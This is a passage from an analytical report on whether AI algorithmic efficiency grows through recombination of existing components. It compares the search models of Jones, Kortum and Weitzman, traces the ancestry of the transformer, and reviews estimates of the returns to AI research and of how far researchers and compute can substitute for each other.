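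Such results depend on how finely the codes divide technology. The Patent Office has about 450 broad classes, which form about 100,000 pairs, and more than 150,000 subclasses, which form over 11 billion. Two patents can combine the same classes but different subclasses. A patent with more codes is also more likely to include a pair that no earlier patent lists. The shares therefore don't measure how much technological progress comes from recombination, and they give a trivial patent the same weight as a major one.

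Fleming and Sorenson (2001), in *Technology as a Complex Adaptive System*, came closer to measuring value. They used later citations to measure the usefulness of more than 17,000 American patents granted in 1990. They also estimated how strongly each patent's components depended on one another, based on how readily inventors had combined those components before. Usefulness was highest at intermediate levels of dependence and fell when the components were highly interdependent. Changing one part of a tightly connected design upsets the others, which makes good combinations hard to find. Citations are a rough measure of usefulness, but the result is a reason to doubt that $p$ is the same for all kinds of component.

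### Does recombination crowd out new components?

If nearly everyone recombines existing components, new ones might stop appearing. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, studied this in the pharmaceutical industry, treating functional groups, the clusters of atoms that govern a molecule's properties, as the components. Most drugs are small molecules, which a standard algorithm can split into these groups. Teng classed a drug as novel if it contained a functional group that no earlier drug in the data had, and as a recombination if it combined known groups for the first time.

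Among patented anti-allergic drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent were recombinations and 13 per cent were novel. In 44 per cent of cases the recombination included a group new to the firm but pioneered by another, and in 35 per cent the firm used only groups it had used before. Novelty declined over time as recombination rose.

Teng's model offers an explanation for that pattern other than recombination crowding out novelty. As the pool of known groups gets larger, a firm that searches for a new one is more likely to find one that somebody else has already found. The larger pool also gives every firm more to recombine. Novelty therefore becomes rarer while growth continues. When Teng removes recombination from the model, growth falls by 80 per cent at first and eventually to zero.

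These last figures come from a model that Teng fitted to one group of drugs with relatively simple molecules. The falling share of novel drugs is also compatible with some crowding out. A count of drugs understates the importance of novelty. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new functional group drew a larger stock market response and more citations than recombinations did. And a new group is valuable beyond the drug that introduces it, because later drugs can use it. In Teng's model, a subsidy for novelty boosts growth strongly but temporarily, whereas a subsidy for recombination raises it permanently.

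### The ancestry of the transformer

The transformer is a good test case for AI because it is important and its designers documented where its parts came from. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) as a system for translating text.

Its central component, attention, came from earlier work on translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio described it in 2014 as an addition to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Until then, such a network had to compress the whole source sentence into a single list of numbers before translating it. With attention, it could weight the source words differently for each word of the translation. By 2016 Cheng, Dong and Lapata had applied attention within a single text, so that the network could use the earlier words when processing each new one. Other groups soon used similar methods,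 which became known as self-attention.

The other main parts have equally clear sources:

- Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. He, Zhang and colleagues introduced them for image recognition in 2015.
- Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside a network within a stable range. Ba, Kiros and Hinton proposed it in 2016, with recurrent networks particularly in mind.
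- Feed-forward layers, in which signals pass through without loops, are decades older. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised the standard way of training them in 1986.
- Adam, the optimiser, adjusts the size of the update separately for each parameter. Kingma and Ba published it in 2014.

The transformer joins most of these in one short formula. Each of its layers consists of sub-layers, and a sub-layer $F$ is either attention or a small feed-forward network. For an input $x$, the output is

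$$\text{LayerNorm}\big(x + F(x)\big)$$

The sum is the residual connection, and the function applied to it is layer normalisation. Adam sets the network's parameters during training but is not part of the network.

Vaswani and colleagues also contributed ideas of their own. They ran several attention operations side by side in each layer, which they called multi-head attention. Their tests suggest that this mattered, since translation quality was 0.9 points lower on the standard scale with a single head than with the best setting. They divided the attention scores by a constant that depends on the length of the vectors, to keep the scores from growing too large. Because attention by itself ignores word order, they also added a wave-like numerical code for each word's position, but position codes learned by the network, a method others had already used, worked almost equally well.

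The best translation systems before the transformer relied on recurrent or convolutional networks and used attention as a supplement. The largest step in designing the transformer was to leave out both recurrence and convolution. Without recurrence, the model could process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suited the parallel hardware that developers were using.

The transformer's omission of recurrence fits one version of the recombination view better than another. In the version where designers choose among the $2^M$ subsets of the components available in 2016, the transformer's designers selected a subset that included attention and residual connections but not recurrence. Researchers in Weitzman's model only join pairs of ideas, so the model doesn't describe removing a component. It can still describe much of the path to the transformer, because there were useful intermediate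 designs. Google's 2016 translation system combined attention and residual connections with recurrent layers, and a 2017 system from Facebook combined them with convolution. Like the simpler circuits in Arthur and Polak's program, these designs were useful in their own right. They also showed, before the transformer, that attention worked well alongside residual connections.

Listing the components that went into the invention makes it look easier than it was. Five known components have only 32 subsets, which a laboratory could test in an afternoon if the runs were small. But nobody in 2016 knew which five to choose. If researchers had been choosing from 50 published components, there would have been about 2.1 million ways to pick five, even before deciding how to connect them.

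### Recombination in hindsight

The history of the transformer is also open to the objection that a historian can describe any invention as a recombination in hindsight, since everything has parts and most parts have precedents. The transformer recombines existing components if "attention" is a single entry on the list, but if multi-head attention is a separate entry, the transformer introduced a new component and would be novel under Teng's rule. The same facts fit both descriptions, and a theory that can fit every possible history by changing the list of components doesn't explain any of them.

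The complaint is right about single cases, including the transformer, but it has less force against a study whose list of components and rule for novelty are set independently of the result. Teng's study comes close to that standard, because chemistry determines the functional groups, and 13 per cent of the drugs did contain a new one. Patent codes are less independent, since the Patent Office revises its classes as technologies develop and reclassifies older patents to match. AI research has no accepted equivalent of functional groups or patent codes. A comparable study would have to list the components at a given date, decide what would count as a new one, and then measure how much of the later gain in algorithmic efficiency came from combinations of the listed components.

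No one appears to have published a model that fits recombination to data on AI efficiency. Teng observes that the economic literature has mostly treated combinatorial growth as a metaphor and has seldom measured it. Bazzichi and colleagues include AI in a model of recombination, but they treat it as a tool that changes which ideas firms try to combine, and they don't try to explain algorithmic efficiency.

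Such a fit would need a dated list of components, a record of which models used each one, and the compute-equivalent gain from each combination. It would also need a record of failed combinations, because the share $p$ is the number of successful combinations divided by the number researchers tried, and published papers mostly report the successes. AI developers have records of their unsuccessful experiments but rarely release them, so outsiders can't tell whether the field is above the threshold at which new components generate more than they use up, or how close it has come to the limit on testing.

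## When the two models predict the same curve

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones gives each combination its own quality, whereas Weitzman classed combinations as useful or useless. Jones then works out how fast the best combination found improves as researchers test more of them. That rate depends on how quickly the number of tests grows and how rare very good combinations are. Under some assumptions about both, recombination produces the same growth path as the knowledge-stock equation.

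Jones calls components "ingredients" and combinations "recipes". Each recipe's quality is a random draw from a fixed probability distribution, independent of every other recipe's. Researchers learn a recipe's quality by testing it, and producers use only the best recipe found so far.

Jones argues that the distribution of all possible technologies can stay fixed even though some inventions must come before others. New ideas also serve as ingredients for later recipes, so researchers couldn't test the smartphone until they had radio and semiconductors.

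### The chance of beating the best

Let $K$ be the number of recipes tested, $Z_K$ the quality of the best one, and $\bar F(x)$ the probability that a new draw exceeds $x$. Then $\bar F(Z_K)$ is the chance that the next recipe beats the current best. Jones's theorem concerns this chance multiplied by $K$:

$$\lim_{K \to \infty} \Pr\left[K \bar F(Z_K) \ge m\right] = e^{-m}$$

As the number of tests $K$ grows, the distribution of $K$ times the chance that the next test sets a record approaches an exponential distribution with a mean of one. The chance therefore shrinks roughly as $1/K$.

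The best of $K$ draws is at most $x$ exactly when every draw is at most $x$, which has probability $(1 - \bar F(x))^K$. If $x$ is the quality at which $\bar F(x) = m/K$, this probability is $(1 - m/K)^K$, which approaches $e^{-m}$ as $K$ grows.

Jones compares the result to weather records. If temperatures on different days are independent, the chance that the latest of $K$ days is the hottest is $1/K$. After 1,000 tests, the next recipe has on average about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best yet. The actual chance depends on how good the current best happens to be, but nine times out of ten it lies between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 330.

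The theorem holds for any continuous distribution, including one with an upper limit. The shape of the distribution affects how much better the best recipe becomes, but not how often researchers find a new best.

### How fast the best draw improves

The upper tail of a distribution describes how quickly high values become rare. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a Pareto tail, $\bar F(x) = x^{-\theta}$, where doubling $x$ always divides the chance of exceeding it by $2^{\theta}$. A higher $\theta$ means a thinner tail. Ignoring random variation, the theorem implies that $K Z_K^{-\theta}$ stays constant, so

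$$Z_K \propto K^{1/\theta}, \qquad g_Z = \frac{g_K}{\theta}$$

If the number of tests grows exponentially, so does the quality of the best recipe.

An exponential tail, $\bar F(x) = e^{-\theta x}$, is much thinner. Adding a fixed amount to $x$ always divides the chance of a draw above $x$ by the same factor, and the best of $K$ draws is roughly $\ln K/\theta$. If $K$ grows exponentially, $\ln K$ grows linearly, so the best recipe improves by the same amount each year and its growth rate falls towards zero.

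| Increase in the number of tests | Exponential tail | Pareto tail, $\theta = 2$ | Pareto tail, $\theta = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thousand to a million | 2x | 32x | 1,000x |
| A million to a billion | 1.5x | 32x | 1,000x |

Jones still gets exponential growth from a thin tail by making the number of tests grow much faster. Suppose researchers have tested every subset of $M$ components, so that $K = 2^M$. Then $\ln K = M \ln 2$, and under an exponential tail the best draw is proportional to $M$. If $M$ grows exponentially, the best draw grows at the same rate. Going from 10 components to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to a million and doubles the best draw. Doubling it again takes 40 components and about a trillion recipes.

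The result extends to other thin-tailed distributions. With the normal distribution, for example, the best recipe grows at half the rate of $M$. These distributions differ in how fast the number of tests must grow for the best draw to grow at a steady exponential rate, and Jones works this out for each one. The table leaves out constants.

| Distribution | Best draw after $K$ tests grows with | Growth in $K$ needed for steady exponential growth |
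| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-Pareto, exponent 1 | $e^K$ | The same number of new tests every year |
| Pareto | $K^{1/\theta}$ | Exponential |
| Lognormal | $e^{\sqrt{\ln K}}$ | $\ln K$ rises with the square of time |
| Exponential | $\ln K$ | $K = 2^M$, with $M$ growing exponentially |
| Gompertz | $\ln(\ln K)$ | Faster than $2^M$ with $M$ growing exponentially |

The first row reproduces Romer's 1990 result that a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. Jones presents it as an illustration of the method, because such a thick tail implies far greater inequality between firms than the data show. In the lognormal row, testing every subset of an exponentially growing set of components would make growth accelerate.

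### What one unit of effort can test

In the simplest version of Jones's model, each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients a year and learns the quality of every recipe that those ingredients make possible. The 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes and the 31st about a billion, but both take the same effort to evaluate. In Weitzman's model, each pair that researchers test uses additional resources.

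Neither Jones nor Kortum applies these models to AI, so applying them to algorithmic efficiency is an extrapolation. In AI research, testing a recipe usually means training a model with it. If each recipe needs its own training run, and every run uses the same amount of compute, the number of tests can grow no faster than experimental compute. Suppose the total number of recipes tested starts at 1,000 and triples every year. Under an exponential tail, the best recipe improves by 16 per cent in the first year and by only 6 per cent in the eleventh. For algorithmic efficiency to keep growing several-fold a year, the tail would then have to be much thicker, such as Kortum's Pareto. The supply of combinations would matter only because it ensures that researchers never run out of recipes to test.

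*Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research* (2026) describes automated research as a search in which a system proposes candidates, a verifier evaluates them, and the system keeps its best result. This fits the accounting here, since the natural budget for such a search is the number of verifications, which corresponds to $K$ rather than $M$.

Jones anticipates the objection that nobody could evaluate so many recipes. He suggests that only the good ideas may take time, because researchers can dismiss bad ones like chicken ice cream at once. The number of possible lines of play in chess also grows combinatorially, yet grandmasters often find the move that a computer prefers after searching billions of positions. In the simplest version of the model, the number of ideas that beat the current best is constant per researcher, so the workload looks manageable if only those ideas need careful study.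 Jones also notes that research teams have grown, perhaps because evaluating the best recipes takes more people.

This defence fits poorly with the assumption that draws are independent. If they are, earlier tests contain no information about an untested recipe, so researchers can't dismiss it without at least a quick test. A chess player can ignore most moves because similar moves have similar consequences. Jones leaves correlated draws to later work, though he expects the result to survive if the correlation fades quickly.

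Training runs provide information about recipes other than the one tested. If the effects of 20 components didn't depend on one another, 20 runs, each adding one component to a common baseline, would be enough to identify the best of the million subsets. If every effect depended on all the other components, researchers might have to test every subset. AI research lies between these extremes, and better prediction could move it towards the first. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models AI's contribution to science in this way. But Jones's result requires the number of recipes that researchers can evaluate with a given amount of effort to double each time they add a component, and nothing about training runs guarantees that.

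### Efficiency or its logarithm

The conclusion also depends on what the random draw measures. Suppose the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, $\ln A$, has an exponential tail. Then

$$\Pr[\ln A > y] = e^{-\theta y} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \Pr[A > x] = x^{-\theta}$$

so $A$ itself has a Pareto tail with the same $\theta$. Jones and Kortum both point out this equivalence. For AI, it means that the same thin tail leads to different forecasts depending on whether it applies to efficiency or to its logarithm:

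| | Tests grow exponentially | $K = 2^M$, with $M$ growing exponentially |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential tail in $A$ | $A$ grows linearly | $A$ grows exponentially |
| Exponential tail in $\ln A$ | $A$ grows exponentially | $A$ grows faster than exponentially |

If researchers test every subset of components as the number of components rises from 10 to 20 and then to 40, efficiency doubles each time when $A$ has an exponential tail. If $\ln A$ has the exponential tail instead, with $\theta = 1$, efficiency rises about 1,000-fold and then a further million-fold.

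The logarithmic version is worth taking seriously for AI because researchers often judge a method by how much it reduces a model's loss, and the compute needed to reach a given loss rises steeply as the loss falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the removable part of the loss falls with the 0.1 power of training compute. A method that cuts this part by 7 per cent then has a compute-equivalent gain of 2, and one that cuts it by 21 per cent has a gain of 10. The distribution of methods can therefore be thin-tailed when measured by loss reduction but thick-tailed when measured by compute-equivalent gain. This doesn't establish which tail AI methods have, but a claim that the tail is thin is incomplete without the unit of measurement.

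### One equation for both processes

Both search models reduce to the idea production function. In Kortum's case, suppose each unit of research effort $R$ tests one recipe, so that $\dot K = R$. The growth rate of the best draw is $1/\theta$ times the growth rate of $K$, and $K$ is proportional to $Z^{\theta}$. Substituting gives, for some constant $k$,

$$g_Z = k R Z^{-\theta}$$

This is Jones's 1995 function with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = \theta$. Here $\beta$, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is the thinness of the tail. Returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are therefore $1/\theta$.

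*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), an earlier version of the same work, noted a similar equivalence. Economists who measure the effect of research on productivity usually assume that productivity growth is proportional to growth in the accumulated stock of research. Kortum derived that equation from random search, with a coefficient of $1/\theta$. Economists had treated this coefficient as a property of the production process. Estimates of it were generally below 0.1, which implies a $\theta$ above 10.

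In Jones's recombination model, researchers add components according to

$$\dot M = c R^{\lambda} M^{\phi}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\phi$, which is below one, captures whether earlier components make it easier or harder to evaluate new ones. Under an exponential tail, the best draw is proportional to $M$, so its growth rate is

$$g_Z = k R^{\lambda} Z^{-(1-\phi)}$$

with a different constant $k$. This is the 1995 function again, now with $\beta = 1 - \phi$. Jones himself observes that once $M$ is large, the problem becomes "a completely standard semi-endogenous growth model", the name economists give to models in the tradition of that 1995 paper.

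A knowledge-stock equation can therefore be the aggregate form of a recombination process. In the earlier example, research effort grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples. The 1995 function produces this curve for $A$ with $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.83$. A search that tests one recipe per unit of effort produces the same curve with a Pareto tail of exponent 0.83, and so does a search through all subsets with an exponential tail, if the number of components triples each year. In that last case, a rise from 20 components to 60 increases the number of recipes from a million to about $10^{18}$. At $10^{19}$ FLOP a test, trying each one separately would take about a trillion times the compute used to train a leading model in 2023.

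Even a sudden change in research effort would not distinguish the models if their parameters stay constant. If effort stops growing, the growth of $A$ fades at the same pace in all three. Better aggregate data would not distinguish them either. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on training compute after 2024 to improve estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. That data would make the estimate of $r$ more precise, but a forecaster still couldn't tell whether the value came from the tail of a distribution or from the way existing knowledge affects researchers' productivity.

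Two processes that produce the same curve could still respond differently to changes that the aggregate equation leaves out. For example, a tool that lets researchers predict the results of untested combinations could change how $K$ depends on effort. In the aggregate data, $\lambda$, $\beta$ or $k$ would then appear to change with no visible cause.

### Counting ideas

The number of new ideas that beat the current best is more informative than the trend in $A$. If researchers have tested $K$ recipes and test $\dot K$ more per unit of time, each new recipe has about a $1/K$ chance of setting a record, so records arrive at a rate of about $\dot K/K$. This holds for any continuous distribution of quality, whether quality is measured as $A$ or $\ln A$, because both scales rank recipes in the same order. The rate of new records therefore shows how fast the number of tested recipes is growing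 in proportional terms. Combined with the trend in $A$, it also gives information about the tail of the quality distribution.

In Kortum's model, $K$ grows exponentially, so the flow of records, $\dot K/K$, is constant. Each record improves on the last by the same percentage on average, which is enough for exponential growth. Kortum showed that only the Pareto distribution has this property. In Jones's model, the flow of records is $\dot K/K = \ln 2 \cdot \dot M$, which rises exponentially with $M$. Under an exponential tail, each record adds the same absolute amount on average, so its percentage gain shrinks as the best recipe improves.

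Suppose ten improvements triple algorithmic efficiency in one year. For efficiency to triple again in each of the next two years, Kortum's model requires ten improvements a year, averaging about 12 per cent each. Jones's model with an exponential tail requires 30 in the second year and 90 in the third, each adding the same absolute amount to $A$ as a first-year improvement. Staff at leading AI developers grew about two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The number of improvements per employee could therefore stay fairly steady in Jones's model, but would fall by more than half each year in Kortum's.

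Kortum designed his model to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant while research employment rose. The US Patent Office granted about 40,000 patents to American inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Jones argues that later data do not support this pattern. By 2019 the annual total had reached 390,000, including 186,000 of American origin. In Kortum's model, a rise on that scale would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, which did not happen.

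The comparison depends on which patents are counted. Kortum excluded patents by foreign inventors because their research mostly took place abroad, and acknowledged that the American data would show a clear upward trend if they were included. Jones prefers to count all patents because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they originate. Legal reforms have also changed what counts as a patentable invention, so a patent in 2020 may not represent the same kind of idea as one in 1980.

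Jones therefore looks at other measures. Kelly and colleagues used the text of patents to identify breakthroughs, defined as patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones. The annual number of breakthroughs rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, and even without computers and electronics it grew by 2 per cent a year after 1950. Patenting increased in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the legal changes could have had much effect. Academic publications grew by 3.3 to 4.4 per cent a year from 1970 to 2020.

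These figures favour a rising flow, but they don't match Jones's prediction closely. Breakthrough patents fell sharply during the Second World War, were fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, and then increased about eightfold by 2002. Publications are a weaker measure, because a paper can report a useful result without improving on the best existing method.

More recent evidence also points to a rising flow. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched patents to all American firms with employees. Both patents and breakthrough patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, whereas Kortum's model predicts a steep fall in patents per unit of research. Fort and colleagues did find a fall among publicly traded firms, which suggests that earlier studies of those firms missed a growing share of invention. They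 caution that patents represent only some ideas, and that the ideas firms don't patent might be getting harder to find.

The thin-tailed model, in turn, has trouble explaining why differences between firms persist. Under an exponential tail, the average gap between the best draw and the second best stays constant in absolute terms, so the percentage gap shrinks as both improve. If firms' productivity and profit margins came from such draws, the differences between firms would gradually disappear. Jones concedes that his model would need a separate explanation for why they haven't. Kortum's model doesn't need one, because its Pareto tail produces lasting differences.

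None of this evidence measures AI methods directly. The corresponding test would count the methods each year that beat the best known method at a fixed amount of training compute, and record the compute-equivalent gain of each. Counting AI papers would be a poor substitute if many of them test similar ideas. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) argues that the effective diversity of a search often shrinks as the search grows, in which case independent draws grow more slowly than the number of papers. It also reports that each successive breakthrough, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 to large language models, raised the field's capacity for ideas, which were then exhausted more steeply. Such surges fit neither Kortum's constant flow nor Jones's steadily rising one. A forecaster who fitted either model to the years just after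 a breakthrough would probably overestimate the number of new ideas in later years.

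## What estimates of the returns to AI research show

The knowledge-stock model depends on a stable relation between research effort and algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters summarize this relation as the returns to research, $r = g_A/g_R$. They care most about whether $r$ is above one, because that is roughly the condition for progress to keep accelerating once AI systems do all the research. Central estimates for AI and related software run from 0.8 to about 4. Most are above one, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true value for AI could be above or below one.

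### Measuring the growth of research effort

To calculate $g_R$, the spending-weighted growth of research effort, a forecaster needs the growth rate and spending share of human researchers ($L$), experimental compute ($E$) and the inference compute that runs AI systems on research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues collected the published figures for each input.

| Input | Growth per year | Share of spending | Main weakness |
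| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human researchers | 2x to 3x, 2023–2025 | About a third of the cost of training models, by one estimate | Staff counts include people who do no research |
| Experimental compute | 3.3x, from the growth of AI chips in total | Unknown; experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 | Chips also train and serve finished models |
| AI inference for research | No data | No data | Companies don't publish it |

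The unknown shares of spending on staff and compute greatly affect the estimated growth of research effort only when the two inputs grow at very different rates. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, research effort grows 3.0-fold when staff accounts for a third of spending and 2.7-fold when it accounts for two-thirds.

AI inference may already be such a case. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this to mean that research effort is now growing much faster, but they leave inference out of their calibration because its share of spending is probably still low. If the share rose from 0.05 per cent to 5 per cent, weighting each step of the rise by the share at the time, as the calculation of $g_R$ requires, would add only about 5 per cent to research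 effort, before any allowance for better AI systems. Weighting the whole rise by the final share would overstate the increase, giving 26 per cent.

For their own rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, which makes $r$ equal to one. The efficiency figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, but the staff figures start in 2022 or 2023. If companies hired more slowly before then, $r$ was higher than one.

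### Estimates from vision, chess and other software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho describe alternatives to dividing one average growth rate by the other. With more data, researchers can fit the whole idea production function, including random variation around it. They can also start with a broad range of plausible parameter values and use the available data to narrow it, which suits fields with few observations.

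Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects Epoch AI's results for several fields. It defines $r$ as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. On a steady path, $r$ equals $g_A/g_R$ because cumulative and current effort grow at the same rate. The last two rows of the table come from other sources. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

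| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90 per cent interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Three subfields of AI, as cited by Chan and colleagues | 1.2 to 1.9 |
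| Language models, calibration by Cunningham and colleagues | 1 |

Among the estimates with a published interval, the one for vision is the most relevant to AI training. It covers 2012 to 2022, when the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, and measures effort by the number of researchers in the field. The estimate for algorithms in general is much less reliable. Forethought divides a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Nearly half of the algorithm families behind that median barely improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year.

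The chess estimate, based on the open-source program Stockfish, shows how much a single discovery can matter. Developers have updated Stockfish frequently since 2013. Erdil and his co-authors converted its playing strength into efficiency, counting about 99 points on the standard rating scale as a doubling. Efficiency rose fairly steadily until 2020, then jumped when developers added a neural network. A model of smooth progress with ordinary random noise fits such a jump badly, and the choice of noise model substantially affects the estimated $r$. The neural network also came from research outside computer chess, so a count of chess programmers misses much of the effort behind it. On the recombination view, adding the network was an ordinary event in which developers joined two existing components.

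Most of these estimates leave out experimental compute. Suppose efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers grows 1.5-fold. If researchers are the only input, $r$ is 2.3. If experimental compute triples each year and accounts for 60 per cent of spending, research effort grows 2.3-fold and $r$ is only 1.1.

Forethought raises its estimate of $r$ by up to a factor of two for post-training and other gains that multiply training efficiency, and perhaps by another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measures miss. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which it lowers to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. These adjustments are judgements, and the upward ones increase measured progress without increasing measured effort, which overstates $r$ if the original count left out the people working on post-training.

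### How the choice of measure moves $r$ across one

Even if the growth of research effort were known exactly, the range for $r$ would still be wide. If each year effort grows 2.5-fold and efficiency triples, $r = \ln 3/\ln 2.5$, or about 1.2. The table gives $r$ for other rates.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Effort grows 2x | Effort grows 2.5x | Effort grows 3x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
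| 1.5x | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 3x | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10x | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

All three efficiency rates are among the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list. The lowest is a pre-training figure for small models, the middle one is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training, and the highest is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training. With effort growing 2.5-fold, the lowest rate gives an $r$ well below one and the highest gives an $r$ well above it. Ho and colleagues' interval of 1.5x to 64x a year gives almost the same lower bound on $r$ and an upper bound of 4.5. Even that range may be too narrow, since Whitfill's crude correction for selection bias would cut progress to 13 per cent a year and $r$ to about 0.13.

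The growth of effort matters less, but the answer in the middle row depends on it. If efficiency triples each year, $r$ is 1.6 when effort doubles and 1.0 when it triples, and published figures for staff growth range from doubling to tripling.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Past estimates of $r$ come from a period when staff and compute grew together. A forecaster who applies them to a future with abundant AI labour and a fixed supply of chips must also know the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, between labour and experimental compute.

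Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate it. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies minimise costs, their purchases reveal how easily one input replaces the other:

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

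Here $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute buys much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means people and compute are strong substitutes.

This specification assumes that the amount of compute a useful experiment needs does not depend on the size of the largest models. But researchers may have to test ideas near the scale of those models, so a fixed amount of compute would allow fewer useful experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version that replaces experimental compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run, which is proportional to $E/T$, where $T$ is training compute. This version gave an estimate for $\sigma$ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model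 does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price trends. One uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending towards compute, as buyers do when a substitute becomes cheaper. The other version uses the price of a frontier-scale experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. By that measure, companies shifted their spending towards the input that was becoming more expensive, as buyers do when they need both inputs together.

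The disagreement greatly affects how much extra labour raises research effort. If labour rises 100-fold while experimental compute stays fixed, and both start with equal weight as in the earlier example, research effort rises about 35-fold when $\sigma$ is 2.58 but not at all when it is zero.

Both estimates are uncertain because companies rarely publish their experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant over time, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The second version fits the data very closely, but this is weak support because the assumption puts training compute on both sides of the equation. The 90 per cent figure for OpenAI's experiments suggests that its experimental compute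 was nine times its training compute, not a third of it. A constant error of that size would leave both estimates of $\sigma$ unchanged, but a ratio that changed during the decade could distort them.

The evidence for substitutes also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. An alternative calculation lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below one, which would make the inputs complements. Research effort would then rise only about sevenfold in the example.

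Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, both because of the quality of the data and because nobody knows whether the need for experimental compute grows with training compute. Chan and colleagues also consider that question unsettled. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

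Evidence from the wider economy mildly suggests that research capital and research labour are complements. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) measures research output using American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimates an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.7 to 0.8. Research capital covers much more than chips, so this estimate is at best a starting point for AI.

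### What the data cannot separate

Research effort and efficiency have both grown roughly exponentially, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes to the flow of new knowledge. Researchers can still estimate the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, but not the separate values. *Estimating Idea Production* illustrates the problem with American productivity data, in which the logarithms of productivity and research input have a correlation of 0.974. Because of this correlation, 67 annual observations provide about as much information on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately as three uncorrelated ones would. Data on AI research cover far fewer years.

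The same analysis also raises doubt about whether research effort affects progress at all. If it had no effect, $\lambda$ and the true $r$ would both be zero, but dividing the two growth rates would still give a positive number because both series rise. When Erdil and his co-authors fitted the full model to the American data, they could not reject $\lambda = 0$ at the usual level of significance. They also report that, in many cases, no available measure of research input significantly improves the fit. It would be odd to conclude that research is useless, but the belief that more effort produced the progress has to rest on other reasons, since the two trends alone hardly support it.

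Developers publish little about their recent methods or training compute, so estimates of efficiency since 2024 are especially uncertain. Each company also uses methods that others have published, so dividing its gains by the growth of its own staff credits its employees with work done elsewhere. Counting everyone in the field avoids this, but a few companies can grow much faster than the field as a whole, so the choice of whom to count can change $r$ considerably.

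Total headcount is a poor measure of research effort, even within one company. If total staff grows 2.5-fold a year because the company is hiring salespeople, while its research staff doubles, using total staff overstates the growth of research effort and understates $r$. New researchers may also be less productive than those already there, which would also bias the estimate of $r$ downward.

Finally, most studies measure the efficiency of training, but the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can support depends on the efficiency of running a trained model. OpenAI's historical figures for image recognition show similar progress in both, with training efficiency doubling every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. For language models, Forethought compares a doubling time of about 8 months for training efficiency with a halving time of 3.6 months for the cost of running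 a model of fixed performance. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for part of the fall in cost, so Forethought chooses a doubling time between the two, about six months. With effort growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling times of 8, 3.6 and 6 months correspond to an $r$ of 1.1, 2.5 and 1.5 respectively.

### What a wide range still implies

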